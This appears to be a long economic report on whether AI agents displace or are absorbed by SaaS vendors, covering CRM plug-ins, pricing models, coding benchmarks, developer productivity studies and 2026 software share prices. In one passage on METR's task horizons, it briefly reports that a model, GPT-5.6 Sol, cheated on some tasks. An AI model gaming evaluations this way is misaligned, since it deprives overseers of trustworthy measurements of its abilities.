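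Salesforce made a similar move in August 2026, when it announced Claudeforce, a partnership with Anthropic that began with a plug-in containing 37 ready-made sales skills (Salesforce, 2026). Salespeople can ask Claude about a deal or have it update a record without opening Salesforce. Nuñez (2026), in *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude*, calls this a tacit admission that business software may not need its own screens, though at launch only selected pilot customers could use the plug-in. On December 2, Salesforce announced much the same arrangement with OpenAI, called ChatGPTforce, which lets employees update records by voice while keeping the customer's existing permissions and approval rules (Salesforce, 2026).

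These deals are examples of absorption, because the customer keeps the subscription and the agent works through the vendor's rules. They also carry a risk for Salesforce, because staff who spend the day in Claude or ChatGPT don't become attached to Salesforce's screens or notice the other products it advertises there. An AI company that handles every request to the database is also well placed to recommend a cheaper database later. Offering access through at least two rival assistants gives Salesforce some protection.

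Thompson expects every SaaS product to have its own agent that works only within that product, while companies such as Microsoft try to build agents that work across a whole business. A sales forecast may need emails, contracts and invoices as well as the sales database, so the broader agent will often be more useful. If another company owns that agent, the database vendor becomes one supplier among many.

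### A model of connecting many suppliers

How easily a customer could swap one of those suppliers for another depends on what it costs to make separate products work together. Large suites sell partly because their parts already do. In *The Headless Firm*, Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek argue that agents change how this cost grows. Both are founders of a company that builds infrastructure for business agents, so they have a stake in the answer. In slightly simplified notation, a company's total cost of coordination over a period is:

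C = aE + Σ(bk^γ + dqk²) + gT

The first term, aE, is the cost of maintaining E connections between products. If every product needs its own link to every other, n products need n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 190 for 20 products and 780 for 40. If they all use one shared protocol, each product connects once, so n products need only n connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to data and tools, is one such protocol, and Salesforce's plug-in for ChatGPT uses it.

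The second term is the cost of checking the work, summed over all tasks. A task involves k suppliers, and the company checks each one's output with reusable tests. Klein and Wieczorek assume that γ is less than 1, so the cost of these tests grows more slowly than k. But some suppliers' results must also agree with each other, as when one agent issues an invoice and another adjusts the stock. A share q of suppliers is linked in this way, and the cost of checking them against each other grows with the square of k, which the paper treats as a worst case. The last term, gT, covers audits and permissions and is proportional to the number of tasks, T.

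With γ at 0.5 and both b and d at 1, increasing a task's suppliers from 4 to 16 raises the cost of checking from 2 to 4 if none of their results have to agree (q = 0). If q is 0.1, the cost rises from 3.6 to 29.6, about eightfold. Mixing many suppliers therefore makes sense where agents mostly read data or make reversible changes, but not for a bank's core accounts, where everything has to agree. For sales databases and ERP suites, Klein and Wieczorek expect the system of record to stay and the specialist agents around it to become easy to replace.

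If the model is right, companies that use a mature shared protocol should find that connecting one more supplier takes about the same effort whether they already have ten or a hundred. Their total coordination cost per task should also stay roughly level as the number of suppliers grows. Researchers could test both predictions with engineers' work records, especially by comparing these companies with similar ones that build each connection separately. The paper's only evidence so far is anecdotes, such as quick connections through MCP.

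There are good reasons for doubt. Companies have tried to split their software into interchangeable services before, and the work of keeping the pieces consistent often cancelled out the benefit. Two systems can share a protocol and still define "customer" differently. Klein and Wieczorek think language models can resolve such differences, but they also say that most business processes exist only in people's memories and clicking habits, where an agent can't look them up. A shared protocol also may not stay neutral. They accept that a private owner could come to control it and charge for access, and an incumbent that holds the data is an obvious candidate.

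### Selling finished work

A company that employs someone to answer customers' questions pays for a seat in its support software and a much larger salary. A new vendor whose AI agent answers the questions can compete for both. *The Headless Firm* calls this "Service-as-Software" and notes that companies spend far more on payroll and outsourcing than on software.

Suppose a vendor sells 1,000 seats at $100 a month, for $1.2 million a year. If AI lets the customer cut its staff by 30 percent, the vendor loses 300 seats, or $360,000 a year. It could try to recover this by charging $0.99 per result, as the customer-service software company Intercom does for each conversation its Fin agent resolves. It would need to sell about 364,000 results a year, or roughly 1,000 a day. If running the model costs the vendor 30 cents per result, it would need to sell about 522,000 a year.

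This comes to only about 1,200 results a year for each lost seat, or five per working day, before model costs. If each of the 300 employees used to settle 30 queries a day for 230 days a year, the agents would take over about 2.07 million queries a year, and the vendor would earn just over $2 million. Even with model costs of 30 cents per query, it could lower its price to about 47 cents and still replace the revenue from the lost seats. Competition could push the price lower, and the customer could buy its agents from someone else. But in customer service, an incumbent that keeps the work can plausibly earn more from agents than it loses from seats.

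Few other kinds of software produce so many small results that a vendor can charge for. Oliver Wyman describes how a vendor of personnel software loses revenue when its customer replaces call-centre workers with AI, even though the AI does none of the personnel software's work. The vendor cannot recover that revenue by charging for resolved queries, because its software does not resolve any. To keep its income when the number of users falls from 1,000 to 700, it would have to raise the monthly price per user from $100 to about $143, or 43 percent, for the same product.

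A vendor can charge by the result only if it and the customer can agree on what counts as a result. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the public prices of 75 AI products in September 2026 and found outcome pricing only in customer service, where a vendor can record whether an agent resolved a conversation and show the customer the evidence. But the vendor usually defines "resolved", and a customer who gave up in frustration may look much like one who was satisfied. Customers who get a great result also don't want to share it, according to Nadella, who told Stratechery that outcome pricing "is also called royalty". This reluctance matters little at 99 cents a query, but much more when the result is a large sale.

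Established software companies also sell finished work, even when it reduces the number of seats their customers need. Gupta's main sample consists of 52 product lines from the 50 companies on the Forbes list of leading AI start-ups, and only one, the customer-service firm Sierra, publicly stated that it charges for outcomes. Gupta's other three examples of outcome pricing came from Intercom, Zendesk and Salesforce, which all sold software long before ChatGPT. The count probably misses some start-ups, since 23 of the 52 product lines had no public prices. Gupta also cites a survey of 148 founders in which 24 percent mentioned outcome pricing.

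### How prices changed from 2023 to 2026

Gupta also compiled a timeline of price changes from companies' dated announcements. The table lists those made by established vendors of workplace software.

| Date | Vendor | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Notion | Sells its AI features for an extra fee | Add-on |
| March 2023 | Intercom | Launches Fin at $0.99 per resolved conversation | Outcome |
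| July 2023 | Microsoft | Prices 365 Copilot at an extra $30 per user per month | Add-on |
| September 2023 | Adobe | Includes credits for generating images in its subscriptions | Credits |
| August 2024 | Zendesk | Announces a charge per automated resolution | Outcome |
| September 2024 | Canva | Changes the price of team subscriptions, citing AI features | Subscription price |
| September 2024 | HubSpot | Sells data about prospective customers for credits | Credits |
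| May 2025 | Salesforce | Adds credits per action to its existing price per conversation | Credits, beside a price per conversation |
| June 2025 | GitHub | Updates its billing for Copilot requests beyond a monthly allowance | Usage |
| February 2026 | Notion | Announces credits for its custom agents, effective in May | Credits |

Credits are units that the vendor defines and the customer uses up. Harder tasks use more credits, so heavy users pay more. The vendor can also change the real price without changing the published one, by changing how many credits a task needs. Salesforce's price per conversation is a looser form of outcome pricing than Intercom's, because a conversation can end without solving anything.

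Established vendors mostly kept their per-seat charges and added new ones on top, a pattern Gupta calls "layering, not migration". Of the ten established companies in the timeline, only Notion moved an AI product from a flat fee to credits. Subscriptions were also common among AI start-ups, where 16 of the 29 products with public prices used a flat subscription with a limit on usage.

In the Stratechery interview, Nadella gave two reasons for combining a fee per user with a charge for usage. Departments need predictable spending, which a fee per user provides. But agents that run day and night use a lot of computing power, so software now has a substantial marginal cost, which the usage charge is meant to cover. Nadella expects the combination to last.

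Microsoft's Copilot pricing suggests that AI features may not hold their price. In 2023, Microsoft asked $30 per user per month for Copilot, on top of the underlying subscription. By September 2026, it listed plans with Copilot included at $18 to $32 in total. The two offers may not include the same features, so their prices aren't directly comparable. But if rivals make similar features standard, vendors will find it hard to keep charging extra for them, as Thompson's newspaper comparison implies.

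Gupta works for the payments company Stripe, which sells billing software, but left Stripe out of the sample. A larger limitation is that the timeline records list prices, while big customers negotiate discounts in private. A vendor could keep its list price at $100 a seat while its customers buy fewer seats at $70. The fact that vendors still charge by the seat is therefore weak evidence that they are keeping their revenue.

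### Observations that would separate the two views

| Route | Evidence for displacement | Evidence for absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap code for every vendor | Customers pay much less for the same functions at renewal | Suites take over neighbouring functions and total spending holds up |
| AI companies sell the function | Customers buy an assistant, then cancel their specialised tools | Customers use the assistant through vendors' plug-ins and keep their subscriptions |
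| Agents operate the software | Customers change databases more often, or pay less for them | Charges for agents' usage make up for lost seats |
| Finished work | Newcomers win most contracts for results | Incumbents earn more from results than they lose in seats |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. A customer's move from Salesforce to ServiceNow counts as displacement by AI only if AI did the work or made the move possible. Heavy use of Salesforce through Claude would fit either view until it was clear who was earning the money.

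Gupta proposes more precise tests. He expects seat prices to remain important for established products, and would count himself wrong if more than two of the ten companies in the timeline publicly dropped them for their AI products within 24 months. He also expects outcome pricing to stay limited to fields where both sides can audit the result. Three or more companies publishing prices per result in a field without auditable results would refute that. But a vendor could drop seat prices because seats had stopped selling or because charging for usage earned it more, so the first test is more about how software is priced than whether AI displaces it.

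A better measure would track, over several years, what the same group of customers pays its existing vendors in total for seats, credits and results, minus what the vendors spend running AI models. If the figure holds steady while seats decline, absorption is working. If it falls while the customers' spending on AI companies and new vendors rises, those companies are probably taking the money.

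## What coding agents can build, and how much of it gets used

A company can replace a subscription with its own program only if a coding agent can write one that works, and a cheap copy of an established product hurts the vendor only if people use the copy. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, give good evidence of what agents can write. The evidence on use, mostly from public records of programmers' work and from app stores, is much less impressive.

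### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the most widely quoted measure of coding ability, the task horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has over a hundred tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The 50 percent horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed. It measures the difficulty of the task, not the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

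Malo and colleagues calculate from METR's data that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold each year. It rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 17.4 hours for the best model in the series, from April 2026. That model's horizon drops to 3.1 hours if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time.

The series ends with that model, and METR no longer actively updates it. In January 2026, METR (2026) had noted that the newest models could complete all but a few of its tasks, and it now treats any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR did not trust either figure. If the 129-day trend continued, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week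 in about December 2026, but no comparable measurements exist to confirm this.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most of what a company needs from software. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR compares the people in its tests to new hires or freelancers who know little about the project. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is scored as a whole.

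Running an agent again fixes only some of its failures. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using the older model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Repeated attempts would help only with the remaining third, and only if somebody noticed the first attempt had failed.

### Building a whole application

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) uses tasks that are closer to what a customer would ask for. Each describes a web application in less than a page of ordinary language. One describes a site where people post short messages, follow each other, comment and search. The agent has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build the application. A second AI agent then opens it in a browser and works through 20 to 60 tests of several steps each, such as signing up or submitting a form.

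*Vibe Code Bench*, by Tran, Nashold and colleagues, described the benchmark and reported that the best model completed 58 percent of the work. By October 2026, a selection of recent models scored between 86 and 92 percent, according to Malo and colleagues. At that time, an application passed a test if 90 percent of the steps worked. On November 23, Vals AI began to require every step to work and re-graded the applications that the models had already built, which lowered scores across the board. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9 percent.

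For an application with 40 tests, a score of 83.5 percent means that about 33 features work fully and 7 don't. The score doesn't show whether the failures are trivial or stop people from logging in. Vals AI also gives the agents an advantage that a customer wouldn't have by setting up the database, test payments and email in advance. The tests don't cover security or whether the application keeps working for a year. But the benchmark is harder than real life in one way, because nobody tells the agent what is wrong so that it can try again, as an employee building a tool for colleagues would do repeatedly.

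Computing is now a trivial part of the cost of a small custom application. Nearly all the cost is the time of the people who decide what it should do and check that it does it. Claude Fable 5.2 took about 41 minutes and $22 per application. A version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.6 percent at a cost of 58 cents. Malo and colleagues report that on Aider, an older benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60 percent of the exercises cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 eight months later.

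Business software usually has more parts than these applications. A working product needs screens, a server, a database, log-ins and a way to deploy it, all working together. *SaaSBench* (2026), by Ren and colleagues, tests agents on such systems, using tasks based on real open-source products. According to Malo and colleagues' summary, agents still have difficulty configuring and connecting the parts. The benchmark dates from May 2026, and newer models probably do better, as they did on Vibe Code Bench.

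A program can also pass its tests and still be wrong. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised a coding agent's work on scientific software. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one calculation was physically invalid. An accountant could catch the equivalent mistake in a tax calculation, but a company that relied on the tests alone would miss it.

### Trials of programmers' speed

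Before agents could build whole applications, researchers mostly asked whether AI made programmers faster. In 2023, a controlled study by Peng and colleagues found that people completed a task sooner with an AI assistant. A 2025 METR trial led by Joel Becker found instead that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. According to the programmer Simon Willison, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, took tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

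That result is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (range 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less (range 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

Both ranges include zero, but the trial probably understates the benefit because it missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of those asked said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but considers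 its data very weak evidence of how much more.

Faster work is also not always more valuable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, because that can differ from how much time they saved. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes that would have taken far longer by hand. If the researcher would never have built it without AI, the time saved is large but the value may be small. Similarly, a program that a company builds for itself only because it was almost free to make doesn't displace a product if the company would never have bought one.

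### From writing code to releasing software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to find out how much extra code turns into finished software. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its Copilot tools to compare three generations of AI. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, edit files and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, turn an assigned task into a finished pull request.

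The economists used a matched event study. They dated each developer's first use of a tool from Microsoft's records or from traces on GitHub, such as an instruction file for Claude Code. They matched this developer with a similarly active one who never visibly adopted the tool and who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They then compared both developers' weekly output with their own averages over the 11 weeks before their respective dates. The tool's effect is the difference between the two developers' changes in output.

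The table shows the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved group of related code changes, and a release is a packaged version of a program with a version number and a list of changes. The column for autonomous agents includes only work that the agents submitted themselves.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
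| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

Demirer and colleagues estimate the combined effect of all three generations of tools on a developer's output by adding up the effects of each. Commits rise by about 40 percent with autocomplete alone, 140 percent with interactive agents as well, and 180 percent with all three. The total gain is only about 50 percent for the number of projects and about 30 percent for releases.

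People may adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, in which case their output would have risen anyway. To check this, the economists applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any computer, was associated with an increase of about 23 percent. Even if all of that increase came from busy periods, an effect of that size would explain only a small part of the 109 percent increase for interactive agents. The estimate for autocomplete is also consistent with earlier field experiments, which found gains of about 26 percent from such tools.

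The effects on different developers and tools varied widely around the averages. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. Releases rose by 29 percent among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. The difference between tools may be due as much to who chose each one as to what it could do.

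The release figure is the one people are most likely to quote against displacement, but it excludes most of the developers. The method divides a developer's output by their earlier average, so it drops anyone who had released nothing in the previous 11 weeks, including everybody who published a first program with an agent's help. The study also covers only public projects and leaves out tools such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve people who aren't programmers. An employee who builds a stock tracker for a warehouse would not appear in it. The 30 percent is therefore good evidence of how AI affects established open-source developers, but little evidence of how many programs companies now write for themselves.

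### Why so much code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing the code or deciding what to release. The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and when it is above 1, a large amount of one can mostly replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

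Suppose AI multiplies its contribution by x while human effort stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

[w·x^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here w is the weight of AI's contribution. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3, and with two equally weighted inputs, w is 0.5. Doubling AI's contribution multiplies output by (0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. Multiplying it by ten gives (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, an increase in output of about 26 percent. An unlimited amount of AI effort also gives about 1.26, because the first term falls to zero, leaving only the human half.

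Equal weights are only an illustration. The weights that best fit the data are 0.75 for the previous stage's output and 0.25 for human effort, which raise the ceiling for a single stage to 59 percent. Code has to pass through five more stages before it is released, and each one reduces the gain, giving successive ceilings of about 59, 32, 20, 14 and 9 percent. In this model, unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9 percent if AI did nothing else. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised them by 10 percent. Interactive agents raised them by 20 percent, so they must also be helping with later stages.

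The ceiling would rise if each hour of human effort covered more work, either because agents' code needed less review or because agents did part of the reviewing. In the example with equal weights, if the human side's effective contribution doubled while AI's rose tenfold, output would be 2.5 times as high, compared with 1.26 times before. If agents could do everything on the human side without supervision, there would be no ceiling. The ceiling would also rise if AI and human effort became easier to substitute for each other. With equal weights, unlimited AI could at most double output at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiply it by eight at 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there would be no limit.

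The model also holds human effort at each stage fixed. In practice, a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, so the true ceiling is probably higher even with today's tools. The estimate of 0.25 comes only from data on autocomplete in 2022, and Demirer and colleagues present it as suggestive because the model is so simplified.

The limit on what coding agents can build probably matters less for a small internal tool than for a commercial product, because a team of five that builds a tool to track its own deliveries can see within a day whether it works.

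Later models have strengthened the effect on code. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits was fairly stable through the autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Users of the 2022 autocomplete tool, whose underlying model did not change during the study, showed no such increase. Improvements in the models therefore seem to explain the increase better than users' practice does. It is less clear whether software releases have caught up, because the study's records of developers' activity end in March 2026, several model generations ago. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on later stages of development.

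### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues then examined whether the extra software reaches anyone. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store was 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and rose to about 100,000 by April 2026. In Google's store for Android phones, the monthly number had been falling for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no increase.

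For the first three of these stores, the economists added up how much people used each month's new apps over the following three months. They measured use by ratings for Apple and by downloads for the other two. This total was roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024 for Apple and Android, but it fell for Chrome extensions, continuing an earlier decline.

The new apps don't seem to be serving many people. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent. Total use might stay level even if customers benefited, because people could switch from popular apps to new ones that suit them better, but then most new apps should find at least a few users. Ratings and downloads are rough measures of value.

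The new apps may be worse, or there may be more of them competing for the same attention. The data can't separate these explanations. This matters because better models could improve the apps but wouldn't give people more time to look for them. The records also cover barely a year of agents, and a successful app can take longer than three months to attract users.

This is discouraging for a start-up that plans to copy an established product and sell it. It supports Benedict Evans's view that finding customers and persuading them to pay is harder than writing the code. It is much less relevant to companies that build software for their own use. A program with eight users in one department would look like a failure in an app store, but it could still replace an eight-seat subscription, and its users wouldn't have to find it through a search.

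### More packages and more free alternatives

Programmers also publish packages, code that others can install and reuse. Malo and colleagues counted new packages in four public collections. In PyPI, the main collection for the programming language Python, growth averaged 26 percent a year before ChatGPT's release, 1 percent from then until January 2025, and 23 percent after the first coding agents arrived in February 2025. In crates.io, the collection for the language Rust, growth averaged 39, 19 and 123 percent over the same periods.

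PyPI has therefore only returned to roughly its old rate of growth, while crates.io has gone far beyond it. Both also grew faster when the count excluded seemingly abandoned packages. Malo and colleagues caution that spam and changes in the collections' rules could account for some of the growth, and that the best-fitting date for the acceleration differs between collections. A more direct sign comes from a GitHub search, which found 16.5 million public commits crediting an AI tool in September 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. That count misses code whose authors didn't mention AI and may count copied projects twice.

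To gauge whether the additional code competes with vendors' products, Malo and colleagues counted new GitHub projects that describe themselves as an "open source alternative". These rose from 3.3 per 100,000 new projects in 2022 to 11.9 in the year to autumn 2026. Because the measure is a share, GitHub's overall growth can't explain the increase. Among projects that at least ten people have bookmarked, the rate also rose, from 91 to 290 per 100,000. But a project can call itself an alternative without being able to replace a commercial product, and even at the new rate fewer than one new project in 8,000 uses the phrase.

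The researchers also chose 12 commercial products in advance, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, and searched for free programs that do the same main job. They found 575 candidates, which they treat as an upper limit because some matches relied on keywords. Only a third date from after February 2025, when agents arrived, and vendors had already been competing with the rest for some time.

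Agents seem to have made the most difference for narrow tools. All six alternatives to Screen Studio, which records a computer's screen, appeared after February 2025, as did four of the five alternatives to Smallpdf, which edits PDF files. QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool, gained no new alternatives, perhaps because a general AI assistant can paraphrase text without a separate program. These numbers are very small, but they fit Klotz's expectation that simple utilities are the first products worth building. Some projects are more ambitious, such as the Craft suite, which copies well-known creative and office programs.

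### Who keeps the new software working

A free alternative or an in-house program replaces a subscription only as long as somebody maintains it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source projects that used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In Malo and colleagues' summary, the projects gained speed at first, but their code remained more complex afterwards. In complex code, a change to one part is more likely to affect others, so a programmer has to understand more before changing anything. If the extra complexity later slows the work, a company that judged its new program by the first month would underestimate what it costs to maintain. Malo and colleagues also cite a study by Song and colleagues, which found that an AI assistant brought open-source projects more contributions but also more work to coordinate them, much as Demirer's model of stages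 would suggest.

The study by He and colleagues first appeared in November 2025, before any of the models that now lead the benchmarks. Later evidence weakens their warning somewhat. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues described earlier, agents worked about as well with their own code as with human code, provided that everything they had built before still passed its tests. Complexity may therefore matter less to an agent than to a person reading the code. It still matters to a company that needs its staff to check what the program does or wants to be able to maintain it without an agent.

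In a theoretical paper from 2026, Koren and colleagues predict that coding agents can reduce the feedback and rewards that keep open-source maintainers working. Most new programs, including those that agents write, depend on open-source packages that other people maintain. Maintainers often receive bug reports, recognition or paid support when people use their packages directly. When an agent chooses and installs a package, the agent's user may never visit the project's website or know its name. If maintainers do less work as a result, agents would make programs cheaper to start while weakening the code those programs rely on.

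This is a prediction from a model, not a measurement, and companies that depend on a package could respond by paying for its upkeep. Better agents would not remove the problem by themselves, because people have less reason to contact maintainers when agents choose and install packages more reliably. Agents could offset this by doing more of the maintenance. For now, many of the newer free alternatives depend on very few people. Among the smaller group of projects that name the product they compete with, Malo and colleagues found a median of 4 contributors for the newer ones and 167 for those that existed before ChatGPT, although the older projects have had years longer to attract contributors.

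## What share prices show

Investors reacted to coding agents long before anyone could measure how much people used the new software. In early 2026 they sold software shares heavily, partly because they feared AI would displace the companies' products. By October the main index of these shares had more than made up the loss, but in November shares in some of the best-known vendors fell sharply again.

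### From January to December 2026

Advisor Perspectives' *AI Disruption Fear Sparks Investor Scrutiny of Software Stocks* (2025) described investors as already wary of software in August 2025, before the fall in share prices. The sector also had far to fall, because software and services had grown from less than 6 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to nearly 14.5 percent in the two decades before the market peak of 2021.

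The largest single loss came on January 29, when Microsoft's market value dropped by $357 billion. Microsoft had just reported quarterly results, and investors were worried mainly about its spending on data centres and the growth of its cloud business, which have little to do with customers giving up software products.

The selling that people blamed directly on AI products began a few days later. According to Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026), it followed Anthropic's release of automation tools for several kinds of business. It started with legal and data companies such as Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom, then spread. Fortune (2026) put the loss at $300 billion in one session and also pointed to an argument by Palantir executives that AI was now good enough at writing and managing business software to make many vendors irrelevant. Palantir sells companies a platform for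 using AI, so the argument also promoted its own product.

On the morning of February 5, Reuters' *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026) reported that prices had steadied after a loss of more than $800 billion in six sessions. By the close, the S&P 500 software and services index had dropped another 4.6 percent. Singh and Ahmed, also writing for Reuters, put the total loss since January 28 at about $1 trillion and quoted a fund manager who saw a "sell-everything mindset". Microsoft's fall on a single day accounts for more than a third of that loss.

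The index kept falling until April, when it was more than 26 percent below its late-January level (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). Subscription software vendors did worse than the sector as a whole. Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes 'Dashed on the Rocks'* (2026) reported on April 9 that IGV, a widely traded fund of software shares, had lost more than 27 percent since the start of the year, while an index of SaaS companies had lost almost 40 percent.

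Then prices recovered. Between July and September, the S&P software index had its best quarter since 2020, and on October 6 it reached its highest level since November 2025. Sunil credits strong results from Salesforce, ServiceNow and Accenture, partnerships with AI companies, and a boom in cybersecurity shares.

Share prices fell in two stages in November. After the midterm elections on November 3, investors sold the companies that had gained most from AI. Then, on November 17, Salesforce fell 9.45 percent, ServiceNow 6.51 percent and the IGV fund 3.29 percent, according to Baystreet.ca's *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged*. By November 22, ServiceNow had fallen almost 43 percent since January, according to AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026).

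By early December, software companies' share prices had diverged so much that a sector average would be misleading. Early on December 3, Salesforce was down about 11 percent and ServiceNow 5.5 percent, while five security companies were up between 10 and 14 percent (24/7 Wall St., *Cybersecurity stocks surge at the open while Salesforce drops 11%*, 2026). Salesforce traded at about $170, 19 percent below its opening price on November 17. The S&P 500 ended that week flat (Yardeni, *US SECTORS CALL*, 2026).

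### Why a price can fall while revenue rises

Share prices depend on profits many years ahead, which investors discount because a dollar in ten years is worth less to them than a dollar now. The simplest formula, the growing perpetuity, assumes that a company generates cash C next year and that this amount grows at a rate g for ever. If investors require a return of r a year, the company is worth

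P = C/(r − g)

If a vendor expects $100 million of cash next year, growing at 5 percent a year, and investors require an 8 percent return, the vendor is worth about $3.33 billion ($100 million/0.03). If investors lower their growth forecast to 4 percent, the value falls by a quarter to $2.5 billion ($100 million/0.04).

The change would barely show in the vendor's accounts. Cash in the fifth year would be less than 4 percent below the old forecast, and the gap would take about 30 years to reach 25 percent. If profit margins held steady, revenue would still rise every year. About 75 percent of the vendor's original value came from cash it would generate after the tenth year, and nobody has good information about software purchases in 2037.

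Other changes lower the price by exactly the same amount.

| What changes | Cash next year | Required return | Growth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | 8% | 5% | $3.33 billion |
| Slower growth | $100 million | 8% | 4% | $2.5 billion |
| Higher interest rates | $100 million | 9% | 5% | $2.5 billion |
| Lower profit from now on | $75 million | 8% | 5% | $2.5 billion |

The first two of these losses are especially large because the vendor's shares were already expensive. If investors had required an 11 percent return, the same cut in growth would have lowered the share price by only 14 percent.

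The formula also gives a rough idea of how much displacement would lower the price. If investors were sure that the vendor's cash would shrink by 10 percent a year, they would pay 100/0.18, or about $560 million, which is 83 percent less than before. A fall of a quarter is therefore much too small to mean that investors are sure of this decline, but it could mean that they see a 30 percent chance of it and a 70 percent chance that nothing changes. Investors could arrive at the same $2.5 billion price because they expect slightly slower growth or because they fear a disaster they think unlikely.

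Salesforce's results of December 2 are a real example of how sensitive share prices are to forecasts. Quarterly revenue rose 13 percent, more than analysts had expected, but the company forecast growth of only 8 to 10 percent for the next quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). The middle of its sales forecast was about 1 percent below what analysts had hoped for, and its profit forecast was about 4 percent below. The shares fell by more than a tenth. In the example above, lowering long-run growth from 5 to about 4.6 percent would be enough to cause a fall of that size.

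### The Citrini scenario

The best-known account of what investors feared was a fictional memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Citrini Research, which publishes investment research, wrote it with the investor Alap Shah and released it on February 22, 2026. The memo is dated June 2028, when American unemployment has passed 10 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its peak. Citrini presented it as a scenario, not a prediction.

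The chain of events begins when a large company's purchasing manager tells a software vendor that an AI company could build a replacement, and gets a 30 percent discount at renewal. Vendors cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, so they need fewer user licenses and software revenue falls. Well-paid people who lose their jobs spend less, which leads other companies to cut costs by buying AI too. In an ordinary recession, falling demand eventually makes investment less attractive, but in this scenario a weaker economy gives companies more reason to automate.

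Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published the most detailed reply. It argued that companies adopt new technology slowly at first, and pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were rising. It also argued that heavy demand for computing would limit how far AI replaced people, because computing would become more expensive until people were cheaper again for some work. And higher productivity normally lowers prices, leaving customers more to spend elsewhere.

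These are good objections to the predicted economic crash, which requires every step of the argument to hold. They are much weaker against the first step, because a customer can bargain for a discount without a recession. In the earlier worked example of building and buying, better agents cut the most a customer should pay from $25 to about $17 per user, or nearly a third. An investor could therefore reject Citrini's forecast for the economy and still decide that software companies were worth less.

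### What event studies measure

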